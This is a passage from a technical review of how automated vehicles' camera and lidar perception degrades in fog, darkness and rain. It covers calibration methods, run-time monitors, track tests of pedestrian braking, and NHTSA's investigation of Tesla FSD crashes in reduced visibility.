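| Camera | None | 8.6% | 13.0% |
| Camera | Isotonic regression for each class | 3.0% | 7.4% |
| Camera | The same, adjusted for familiarity | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| Lidar | None | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Lidar | Isotonic regression for each class | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| Lidar | The same, adjusted for familiarity | 1.8% | 6.9% |

Corruption more than doubled the error that remained after isotonic regression. Under corruption, some correction methods barely helped and others helped a lot, although Beemelmanns and colleagues describe the corrected detectors as close to the uncorrected ones. The camera detector's error was 13.0% without correction, 12.0% with a single isotonic correction for all classes, and 7.4% with a separate correction for each class.

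Their own method also measures how closely the network's internal description of an object resembles those of correctly detected objects in the training data. It uses this similarity to adjust the correction, so it can lower the score of an object that looks unfamiliar. The gain on corrupted data was small. It was larger when the team trained and calibrated the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where D-ECE was 3.6%, compared with 5.1% for ordinary isotonic regression. The corruption results are averages over all ten kinds of corruption, so they don't show how well the method works in fog or darkness specifically.

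### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of networks, usually of the same design but trained from different random starting points. If five networks give a possible pedestrian scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.58, and the wide spread shows that the detection is uncertain. A single network's score of 0.9 would not have shown this. Similarly, if the networks draw the box around the object in different places, the box may be poorly placed.

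Ensembles did not help in Beemelmanns and colleagues' experiments. Using six camera networks instead of one raised D-ECE from 8.6% to 9.1% and lowered mAP from 38.3 to 33.2. The researchers think the method of combining the networks' results caused the problem. Many nuScenes scenes contain rows of traffic cones and barriers, and the software merged neighbouring objects into one. It also deleted any box that only one network had found. Another method might do better, so this is weak evidence against ensembles in general.

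The rule for combining boxes from several networks matters a great deal when a pedestrian is faint. If the software keeps a box that any one network finds, the ensemble may detect people whom a single network would miss, but with more false alarms. If it requires agreement, it discards people whom only one network finds. The lidar study *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) calculated uncertainty only for boxes to which at least three networks had contributed.

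### Objects without a box

Correcting the scores can bring back a pedestrian whose box fell just below the threshold. With $T=2$, a box scored 0.15 rises to 0.30 and passes a threshold of 0.25. But this has the same effect as lowering the threshold on the original scores from 0.25 to 0.10, so every false alarm scored between those values comes back as well.

Temperature scaling and isotonic regression only adjust the scores of boxes the network has produced, so they can't help if it produced no box for a pedestrian. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a study of detecting people in infrared images from drones, describes such corrections as merely rescaling fixed predictions. An ensemble can add the missing box only if at least one of its networks detected her. If fog has removed the contrast between her and the background, all of the networks will probably miss her, and there will be no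 disagreement between them for the software to report.

Oksuz and colleagues also tried to judge the whole image instead of each box. They averaged the uncertainty (one minus the score) of the three most confident boxes and rejected the image if the average was too high. On corrupted images, uncertainty rose with the severity of the corruption, and AP was lower where uncertainty was higher. In the driving test with Faster R-CNN, an unfamiliar image had higher uncertainty than a normal one 97% of the time.

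But the unfamiliar images in that test, many of which showed wildlife or house numbers, contained none of the objects the detector had learned to find. To choose the rejection threshold, the team had blanked out every labelled object in a set of ordinary images and treated the edited images as unfamiliar. A method tuned like this reacts mainly to a lack of confident boxes, so it would probably reject a clear but empty road. It could also accept a foggy image in which the detector finds three nearby cars with high confidence but misses a pedestrian behind them.

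## Can a vehicle detect that its own perception is degraded?

A detector assigns confidence scores only to the objects it detects, so the scores can't warn a vehicle about a pedestrian it missed. A run-time monitor is a separate component that checks during driving whether the perception system is still reliable. It has to detect that fog or darkness is hiding objects early enough for the vehicle to react, and trigger a response. It can use the image, other sensors or signals inside the detector.

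A vehicle's response can depend on how bad the conditions are. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (Aher, 2026) proposes a camera health score from 0 to 1. At 0.9 or above, the car drives normally. Between 0.6 and 0.9, it might leave a longer gap to the vehicle ahead or check the camera against another sensor. Below 0.6, it warns the driver, hands over control or carries out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop. Aher presents these thresholds as examples that each manufacturer would have to adjust.

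### Missed degradations, false alarms and delay

Most monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. A more sensitive threshold misses fewer degradations but causes more false alarms. Researchers often summarise this trade-off with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad frame gets a worse score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1.

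False alarms reduce availability, the share of driving time in which the automation can be used. At ten frames a second, a monitor that wrongly rejects 5% of good frames raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. Engineers can require 20 alarms in a row before the car reacts, which removes most isolated false alarms but delays every real warning by two seconds.

At 25 metres a second (90 km/h), a car travels 50 metres in those two seconds. Suppose it enters a fog bank with a stopped car 100 metres ahead, which the detector never finds. Braking at 5 m/s² from this speed takes

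$$\frac{25^2}{2\times 5}=62.5\text{ metres.}$$

A car travelling at 25 metres a second (90 km/h), 100 metres from an obstacle, can brake at 5 metres per second squared. If the monitor triggers braking at once, the car stops with 37.5 metres to spare. After a two-second delay, only 50 metres remain, and the car hits the obstacle at $\sqrt{25^2-2\times5\times50}\approx 11$ metres a second, or 40 km/h. If the car instead handed over to a driver who needed ten seconds to take control, it would travel another 250 metres first.

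### Estimating fog, darkness and dirt from the image

Aher's monitor is a small neural network that estimates the severity of twelve problems from a single image, including fog, rain, snow, low light, glare and a blocked lens. It combines the severities $s_i$, each between 0 and 1, into the health score:

$$H=\prod_{i=1}^{12}(1-s_i)^{w_i}$$

Aher chose the weights $w_i$ to reflect how dangerous each problem is. Fog has a weight of 1.30 and a blocked lens 1.84, so a severity of 0.3 gives a health score of 0.63 for fog and 0.52 for a blocked lens. The score is a product, so one severe problem can make it low even if everything else is fine.

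In tests on artificially degraded KITTI images, the monitor gave a warning when the score fell below 0.8. Aher counted the detector YOLOv8n as having failed when it lost 20% of its mAP. The warning came before the failure in all seven kinds of degradation that caused one, by an average of 0.47 on the severity scale. The lead was 0.50 for fog and 0.30 for both rain and low light.

Converting a lead in severity into seconds requires knowing how fast conditions change. A lead of 0.50 might last ten minutes in slowly thickening fog, or about a second at the edge of a fog bank. The warnings came early partly because of the chosen weights and threshold. Under the formula, the score falls below 0.8 at a fog severity of only 0.16. The monitor also gave warnings for the other five kinds of degradation, including glare, although the detector never reached the failure point under any of them.

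On real photographs from DAWN, the monitor recognised fog, rain and snow with a balanced accuracy of 84.2%. This shows that it can recognise weather after training on artificial images, but not that its health score falls when the detector misses more objects.

Dirt on the lens may cover only part of the view, so its position matters. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) compares methods that classify each tile of an image with methods that label every pixel. Severity is hard to label because two annotators may rate the same blockage differently. Tesla's degradation detection system monitors for reduced camera visibility in production vehicles.

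### Recognising unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution detection checks whether an image differs from the training data. SMIRK, a research emergency-braking system, uses such a check on its input. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) tested the approach on real weather. They used large, general-purpose vision models to turn each image into a list of numbers that describes its content. A statistical model then learned which combinations of numbers are common in clear-weather driving images, and it rejects new images whose combinations are too rare.

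The team set the threshold to accept 95% of normal images and measured how many of ACDC's bad-weather images were also accepted. One of the strongest versions, built on the vision model Grounding DINO, accepted 35% of the rainy images, 4% of the snowy ones, and at most 8% of those taken in fog or at night. It detected artificial raindrops on the lens perfectly, so its difficulty was with real rain that left the lens clear.

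These results may slightly overstate the monitor's performance, because ACDC's camera position changed with the weather and the monitor may have reacted partly to the windscreen glass. Even this version rejected 5% of normal images, the rate that would give a false alarm every two seconds in the example above.

Keser and colleagues also used the score to filter street images from India before a network trained on German streets labelled their pixels. Keeping only the most familiar quarter of the images raised the network's accuracy score from 43.6 to 49.4 out of 100. Familiar images were therefore easier on average, but a car that followed this rule would reject three-quarters of its input to gain about six points.

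Older methods that use the monitored network's own outputs can fail badly. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) tested three of them on networks that classify small photographs. With one network, all three had to reject more than 97% of normal photographs to reject 95% of images of random noise.

### Disagreement between sensors and frames

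A monitor can also compare sources that should agree. If a tracker has followed a cyclist for two seconds and her bounding box disappears although nothing has moved in front of her, the detector has probably missed her. If radar reports an object 60 metres ahead and nothing is detected there in the camera image, one of them is wrong. *Failing to Learn* (2017) is an early example of using such inconsistencies to flag missed objects. Ensemble uncertainty applies the same idea by comparing the outputs of several networks on one image.

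Comparing detections between frames only helps if the detector has found the object at least once. A pedestrian hidden by fog from the start produces no inconsistency between frames. Comparing two sensors can help if they fail for different reasons, but two cameras behind the same wet windscreen may both miss her. Disagreement between sensors also doesn't show which one is right, because radar can report reflections where there is no obstacle. A cautious car that braked for every such report would be available for use less of the time.

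### Predicting missed objects

Engineers can train a second network to predict the detector's misses. They run the detector on labelled images, mark each frame in which it missed something, and train the second network to recognise those frames from the detector's internal activations. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) applies this method to a lidar detector on nuScenes. Its monitor uses four successive frames, covering 1.5 seconds, to predict whether the detector has missed a road user in a corridor 11 metres wide and 50 metres long ahead of the car.

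The detector missed at least one road user in 15% of the test frames. The first two columns of the table come from the test, and the third follows from them and the 15%:

| Frames with a miss that raise an alarm | Frames without a miss that raise an alarm | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

To catch 95% of the bad frames, the monitor must flag about four-fifths of all frames. Only 18% of those alarms are correct, barely more than random alarms would be. Using several frames instead of one raised the AUROC only slightly, from 0.686 to 0.704. The detector's own highest confidence score did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.436, probably because busy scenes contain both more missed objects and more confident detections.

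The monitor could also predict misses half a second ahead about as well as it detected current ones. Yatbaz and colleagues caution that this does not mean the monitor gives half a second of warning, since an object missed now may still be missed half a second later. They consider the monitor a supplement to other evidence and too unreliable to raise alarms alone. They did not separate the results by weather.

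For cameras, Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, trained a similar predictor on BDD100K. It overlooked only 3% of the frames in which Faster R-CNN had missed an object. But its AUROC was 0.716, and about 31% of its alarms were false, based on the published scores. If roughly two-thirds of the frames contained a missed object, which is plausible for BDD100K's crowded streets, a monitor that raised an alarm on every frame would have had a similar share of false alarms. Many of the missed objects would also have been too distant or too well hidden to matter for braking.

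### A monitor made of ten readable rules

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, wanted a monitor whose decisions an engineer could read. It uses fuzzy rules, which can apply to a situation partly instead of fully or not at all. The monitor has eight inputs:

- weather, type of road and time of day, as categories;
- whether the image is blurry and whether its contrast is low, as yes or no;
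- brightness, clearness and contrast, as numbers.

Each rule has a typical example, called a prototype, and predicts whether the detector will miss an object in similar conditions. For conditions $o$ and a prototype $p$, the degree to which the rule applies is

$$\mu(o)=\frac{1}{1+\lVert o-p\rVert^2/\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma$ describes how widely the rule's training examples are spread. The value is 1 at the prototype, 0.5 at a distance of $\sigma$ and 0.1 at a distance of $3\sigma$. The software learns from one image at a time. It updates an existing rule if the image fits one and creates a new rule if it doesn't.

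Salvi and colleagues ran the detector YOLOv5x6 on BDD100K images and recorded where it missed objects. They then trained a monitor to distinguish reliable from unreliable conditions, using 6,127 images and keeping 2,626 for testing. The monitor learned eight rules for reliable conditions and two for unreliable ones. The prototypes for the unreliable conditions were a very dark city street on a clear night and an overcast city street by day. A snowy street by day counted as reliable.

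The team used the rules to write an operational design domain that excluded the two unreliable prototypes, and 87% of the test images fell inside it. They then compared the monitor with others on those images. The table gives percentages of all images tested:

| Monitor | Misses caught | Misses not caught | Needless alarms | Hazardous misses caught | Hazardous misses not caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
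| Random | 20.2 | 19.4 | 23.6 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Naive Bayes | 18.5 | 29.0 | 20.8 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Decision tree | 19.3 | 22.1 | 20.6 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Neural network | 3.3 | 44.2 | 5.0 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fuzzy rules | 1.8 | 39.7 | 1.4 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

A hazardous miss is one that could lead to a collision with a stopped car ahead. The fuzzy monitor caught none of these, although only about 11 images had one. It flagged about 4% of the images with any missed object. Its alarms were right 55% of the time, compared with about 41% for random alarms, so it had learned only a little. The neural network caught most hazardous misses, but only by raising needless alarms on 77% of the images.

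According to the abstract, the fuzzy monitor increases safety more than the other monitors while maintaining availability. The table supports only the claim about availability. Salvi and colleagues argue that little safety was left to gain once the design domain had excluded the unreliable conditions. This is reasonable for hazardous misses, which were rare, but the detector still missed something in about two-fifths of the remaining images. The figures are also inconsistent, because caught and uncaught misses should add up to the same total for every monitor but do not.

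There are two further obstacles to using the monitor in a car. Its weather, road type and time of day came from BDD100K's labels, so a car would need its own way to recognise them. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) examines one candidate, vision-language models, which can describe images in words. Time is also short. In the team's scenario, the tracker loses a stopped car after nine missed frames, and five more lead to a crash. At the ten frames a second they assume, those 14 frames last 1.4 seconds, less than the delay in the example above.

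The readable rules may be more useful to engineers before the car is on the road. They could examine the rule for dark city streets, then collect more images of those streets or exclude them from the design domain.

### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

The main objection to out-of-distribution detection is that it identifies unfamiliar input rather than wrong output. An object detector may work well in unusual fog and miss a pedestrian on an ordinary dark road. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) used the known origin of each image to simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, and counted how many of a classifier's errors it would catch. Even when the unfamiliar images showed entirely new kinds of object, the simulated detector typically missed more than 7% of the errors. It missed more when the images had only changed in brightness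 or sharpness, which is closer to the effect of weather.

It would also reject many correct answers. In one example, brightening the images lowered a classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80%. A monitor that rejected all the brightened images would discard four correct answers for every error. These experiments used small photographs of animals, vehicles and house numbers, so the percentages don't apply to driving.

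Results on ACDC suggest the problem occurs on the road. The strongest detector that Mahin and colleagues tested lost about a quarter of its score in rain but nothing in fog. The Grounding DINO monitor rejected at least 92% of the foggy images and accepted 35% of the rainy ones. A car using both the detector and the monitor would stop most often in fog, where detection had held up. The foggy scenes were easier, though, so this comparison probably exaggerates the mismatch.

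Guérin and colleagues recommend judging monitors by the errors they catch, whether or not the input is familiar. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts this standard, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) treats it as a refinement of out-of-distribution detection. Researchers can keep existing methods and change only how they score them. But the scoring depends on labels, and people hidden by dense fog are often unlabeled. A monitor trained on such images would learn to treat the detector's failure to find these people as correct.

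Checking for unfamiliar input is still useful because engineers don't know how often the detector fails in untested conditions, and a predictor of missed objects may be just as unreliable there. Leaving the tested conditions is therefore enough reason for the vehicle to slow down, even if the detector is working. This check doesn't help on an ordinary dark road, where the vehicle needs a monitor that responds to detection errors.

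*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes another check, developed for aircraft. It tests whether the network's internal representation contains the features that its output normally depends on. An image can look valid and produce a confident output even when those features are missing from the representation. Applying this check to missed pedestrians would be harder, because the detector produces no output for a pedestrian it misses.

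A car could also adjust its speed to visibility without predicting individual errors. If tests showed that its detector reliably finds pedestrians up to 50 metres away in a certain density of fog, a car that responds within one second and brakes at 5 m/s² could drive at up to 64 km/h and still stop in time. Engineers would need to measure the detector's reliable range at each level of visibility, in darkness as well as in fog, and the car would need to estimate visibility accurately.

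## What do vehicle tests and crash investigations show?

Track tests measure whether a car stops before hitting a pedestrian dummy. The result depends on the whole system from the camera to the brakes, including the tracker, any radar and the manufacturer's confidence threshold, and studies of a detector alone leave most of this out. However, if the car hits the dummy, the test doesn't show which part failed.

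### Pedestrian braking at night

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, found that AEB with pedestrian detection reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall. The effect is negligible on dark roads, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). Nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen in the dark.

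Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested whether street lighting and brighter clothes would improve the braking. They drove three small 2023 SUVs at 25 miles an hour towards an adult dummy on a crossing. The dummy wore black, white, a reflective jacket over black, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The crossing had no lighting, 10 lux, or the 20 lux that US federal guidance recommends. The table shows the average percentage of its speed that each car lost before any impact, using low beams. An average below 100% means that the car hit the dummy at least once.

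| Car | Street lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
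| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its trials and the CX-5 in 88%. The Forester hit it once in 53 trials. All three cars had forward cameras, and two also had radar. The Forester was probably the one without radar, because Subaru's system relies on a pair of cameras.

Some of these failures seem to result from too little light. With high beams and no street lighting, the CR-V slowed by 40% before reaching the dummy in black and the CX-5 slowed by 68%, both much more than with low beams. A 40% reduction from 25 miles an hour still means an impact at 15 miles an hour.

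Neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed at all for the dummy with reflective strips. Darkness can't explain this, because the strips send light from the headlights back towards the car, so plenty of it should have reached the camera. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have registered separate bright segments instead of a human shape. If so, they failed because the dummy looked unfamiliar, which broader training might fix. Kidd and Spivey could not confirm this because they measured the cars' motion, not the detectors' output.

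Each figure in the table averages at most six runs, so small differences mean little. For example, chance may explain why the CR-V did worse in 20 lux than in 10 lux when the dummy wore white. The team also tested only three models, too few to represent cars in general.

The CR-V had earned "advanced", the second-highest rating, in IIHS's night test, where the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard dummies may encourage manufacturers to tune their systems too narrowly, and recommend varying the clothes.

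Newer cars are better at avoiding pedestrians at night. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that in tests by the American motoring organisation AAA, pedestrian braking avoided none of the night-time collisions in 2019 and 60% in 2025. AAA also tested a dummy in the high-visibility clothing that roadside assistance crews wear. The clothing's effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, which suggests that IIHS's result was not limited to two models.

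### Water on the windscreen

AAA tested braking in simulated rain in 2021. Its engineers fitted four 2020 models with a nozzle that sprayed the windscreen to imitate moderate to heavy rain, then drove them towards a stopped car. The cars hit it in 17% of runs at 25 miles an hour and in 33% of runs at 35.

The nozzle in AAA's test wetted the glass but not the road ahead, so longer braking distances on wet asphalt probably don't explain the collisions. The result is consistent with the experiments in which single drops on the glass lowered a detector's confidence. The test did not include spray from other vehicles, reflections or slippery asphalt, all of which a real storm would add.

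### Darkness in the braking standards

In 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127. It requires forward collision warning, automatic braking and pedestrian braking on all new light vehicles (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The pedestrian tests take place in daylight and in darkness, with low beams and with high beams, and the car must not touch the dummy. The test conditions exclude rain, snow and fog, so a car can meet the standard without being tested in bad weather.

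Major manufacturers currently have until 1 September 2029 to comply with the automatic emergency braking standard, FMVSS 127. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving that date to 1 September 2031, and the date for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The agency is still taking comments, although the title of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests the decision is final. The law firm Nelson Mullins notes in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that the 2029 date stands unless NHTSA adopts the change. A court challenge to the standard is on hold.

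NHTSA based the delay on preliminary tests of 2025 models, which found that current systems have trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The agency fears that manufacturers may be unable to certify some cars, which would bar those cars from sale, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. NHTSA has also asked for data on needless braking, which may become more common when systems are tuned to react to pedestrians who are harder to detect.

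Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. As Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, the group finds it odd that the same department is speeding up the approval of autonomous vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking. The Forester's results give the group some support, since a production car could already avoid a dark-clothed pedestrian on an unlit road. But Kidd and Spivey tested at 25 miles an hour, while the standard covers pedestrian braking at up to 45.

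The European consumer programme Euro NCAP has included night-time pedestrian tests since 2018. Its star ratings influence buyers, but manufacturers don't need a minimum rating to sell a car.

### Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

Test tracks rarely have fog or a low sun, so most evidence about how production cars perform in those conditions comes from crashes. The largest official investigation concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which relies on cameras alone. Despite its name, FSD is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise it.

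NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. Its opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla with FSD engaged drove into sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another led to a reported injury. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* identifies the car in the fatal crash as a 2021 Model Y and the other three as Model 3s.

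By 18 March 2026, the count had risen to nine crashes, still with one death. NHTSA closed the evaluation and upgraded it to an engineering analysis (EA26002), which could lead the agency to seek a recall. The number of vehicles under investigation rose from about 2.4 million to 3.2 million.

In 2024 the alleged defect was a failure to react properly to reduced visibility, but it is now a failure to detect degraded cameras and warn the driver in time. Tesla introduced its degradation detection system, a run-time monitor, in 2021, when it began to remove radar from its cars. NHTSA's closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact.

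Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Comparing successive frames might have shown that FSD had lost track of a vehicle, but not that it had never detected one.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla filed its report on the crash on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the monitor the next day. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. "Affected" could mean only an earlier warning, and the update would probably not have changed the other six crashes. NHTSA's opening summary for EA26002 (2026) raises concerns about the monitor both before and after the update, and adds six more recent incidents for analysis. In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which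 cars had it.

### Tesla's claims and NHTSA's questions

TTNews' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026) reports that Tesla did not immediately answer Bloomberg's request for comment on the upgraded probe. Tesla maintains publicly that software can overcome most of the problem. On an earnings call in April 2025, it said a "direct photon-counting" method eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied to a post about FSD's trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A footnote on Tesla's website says that drivers must actively supervise FSD and that it doesn't make the car autonomous.

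If photon counting means using the sensor's raw readings, it could preserve faint differences that ordinary image processing throws away. It could not recover detail from a saturated pixel or restore contrast that fog has reduced below the noise. Tesla has published no test showing how much the method helps in practice.

NHTSA asked for such tests in a letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several of its questions would produce the figures that research on detectors has lacked:

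- the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, with the visibility or fog density where Tesla has it;
- the time between an obscured view, the monitor's recognition of it, the alert and the handover;
- the monitor's correct alarms, false alarms and missed degradations, and the threshold it uses;
- the number of examples of fog, glare and dust in its training and test data.

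In the letter, NHTSA also asked what Tesla had changed since April 2023 to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more hazards. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked why, and requested any study of how this affected drivers. A driver looking at a bright, hazy road could easily miss a silent yellow message, and NHTSA believes the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired.

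Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to the limits of camera-only sensing. The title alone is not evidence that radar would have prevented any of the crashes.

NHTSA's investigation into reduced visibility counts only conditions that the car can't clear, and the agency notes that wipers may be enough for ordinary rain and headlights for darkness. The investigation might therefore exclude a crash on a dark road with no glare, fog or dust, although darkness reduced detectors' performance the most in Mahin and colleagues' tests.

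Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. When Potter described the investigation on 6 October in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*, it was still open and no recall had been announced.

### Robotaxi hours and weather

Tesla also runs robotaxis in Austin, Texas. They began carrying passengers in June 2025, operating from 6 a.m. to midnight. Tesla later moved the closing time to 10 p.m., and on 3 October 2026 Musk announced that it would change to 11 p.m. According to Potter, Musk said the main remaining problem was the risk of running over pets after dark, such as grey kittens on grey tarmac.

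A grey kitten on grey tarmac is especially hard for a camera to detect because it is small and has little contrast with the background. Musk publicly acknowledged that this limits the company's service, which manufacturers rarely do. The same week, he also claimed that cameras "can see very well in the dark" when the software counts photons.

A closing time is a crude way to limit driving in the dark because it reduces night-time miles without excluding night from the operational design domain. In early October the sun sets in Austin soon after 7 p.m., so under the old limit the robotaxis were already driving for more than two hours after dark, and for longer in winter. Musk's explanation doesn't show how often the cars miss an animal, or a person lying in the road, during the hours they run.

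Waymo, whose robotaxis carry cameras, radar and lidar, makes broader claims. Its *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes a system that copes with rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that heats and cleans its own sensors. It reports tens of thousands of miles in snow, compared with more than 100 million fully autonomous miles overall, so snow would make up about a thousandth of Waymo's experience at most. The company gives no crash or detection figures for any kind of weather.

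Snow conditions also vary widely in difficulty. Hunt (2026) describes footage that Waymo released from six locations, showing slush in some cities and a light dusting on a freshly ploughed street in Philadelphia. The Philadelphia cars still had a person at the wheel.

Waymo restricts its service according to local conditions but doesn't publish the limits. In April 2023, several of its driverless cars stopped in dense fog on a San Francisco street and blocked traffic, the *San Francisco Chronicle* reported. The stopped cars were an obstacle that other drivers could hardly see. On 25 December 2025, Waymo suspended its San Francisco service during a flash-flood warning. The suspension is weak evidence about detection, because a flood warning concerns the road more than the sensors. The fog incident is more relevant, because automated cars commonly stop when they can't rely on their perception.

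### A night-time crash in which the sensors worked

An automated vehicle can crash in the dark even when it has detected the object it hits. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle with a safety driver killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2019 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

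The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and its lidar detected her soon afterwards. At about 44 miles an hour, the car was then roughly 110 metres away, almost three times the distance it needed to stop with moderate braking of 5 m/s². But the software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle and back. Each change discarded her earlier positions, so the software could not determine that she was moving into the car's path. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians outside a crossing.

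The software recognised an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

The NTSB could rule out lighting as the cause of the Herzberg crash because it had the car's internal logs. The dashcam video alone, in which Herzberg appears from the dark about a second before impact, might have led viewers to blame the lighting. NHTSA has asked Tesla for similar logs and video from each of the nine crashes, which may show that some had causes other than lost contrast.

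### Unreported crashes and missing mileage

Nine is probably an undercount. Most of the nine came from reports that manufacturers must file under a federal order, and Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labels prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes these gaps may have hidden some crashes. The public can check little of this because many federal crash records are redacted. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, raise the same concern about three newly identified deaths. Such deaths can't be counted for or against FSD's performance in poor visibility without records of the weather and lighting at the time.

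Even a complete count of crashes in fog, glare or dust would not give a crash rate, which also requires the miles driven with FSD in those conditions. The number of vehicles under investigation can't replace mileage, because the 3.2 million are those equipped with FSD, and many of their owners may seldom use it. Suppose that 5% of FSD crashes happen in these conditions. The crash rate there would be about five times the rate elsewhere if the conditions made up 1% of FSD miles, but only about half the rate elsewhere if they made up 10%.

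NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage since July 2024, by model and driving mode but not by weather. Tesla could roughly estimate its mileage in fog and rain by matching its cars' locations to weather-station records. Mileage in glare or dust would be harder to estimate, because glare depends on the direction of the road and the height of the sun, and dust depends on what the wind picks up at the time.

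## Do lidar, radar or broader training data remove the failures?

A camera depends on light from the sun, street lamps or headlights. Lidar and radar send out their own signals, so they work in darkness, but bad weather interferes with those signals too. Broader training data is cheaper than new sensors, but it can't restore information that the camera never recorded.

### Lidar in darkness, fog and snow

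A lidar fires short pulses of infrared laser light and times the echoes, producing a cloud of points at accurately measured distances. Mirza and colleagues tested the lidar detector PointPillars on the three datasets where their camera detector lost 38 to 47% of its score at night. PointPillars did slightly better at night on all three. On A\*3D, its AP for pedestrians rose from 48.8 by day to 50.1 at night. Sunlight adds noise to a lidar's measurements, which may explain the small gain.

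In fog a lidar pulse has to cross the droplets twice. For an object wider than the beam, the returning power falls with distance $d$ as

$$P \propto \frac{e^{-2\beta d}}{d^2},$$

where $\beta$ is the extinction coefficient. At β = 0.03 per metre (a visibility of 100 metres), only 5% of the clear-air echo returns from 50 metres. A lidar that can just detect a dark coat at 200 metres in clear air would lose it beyond about 48 metres in this fog.

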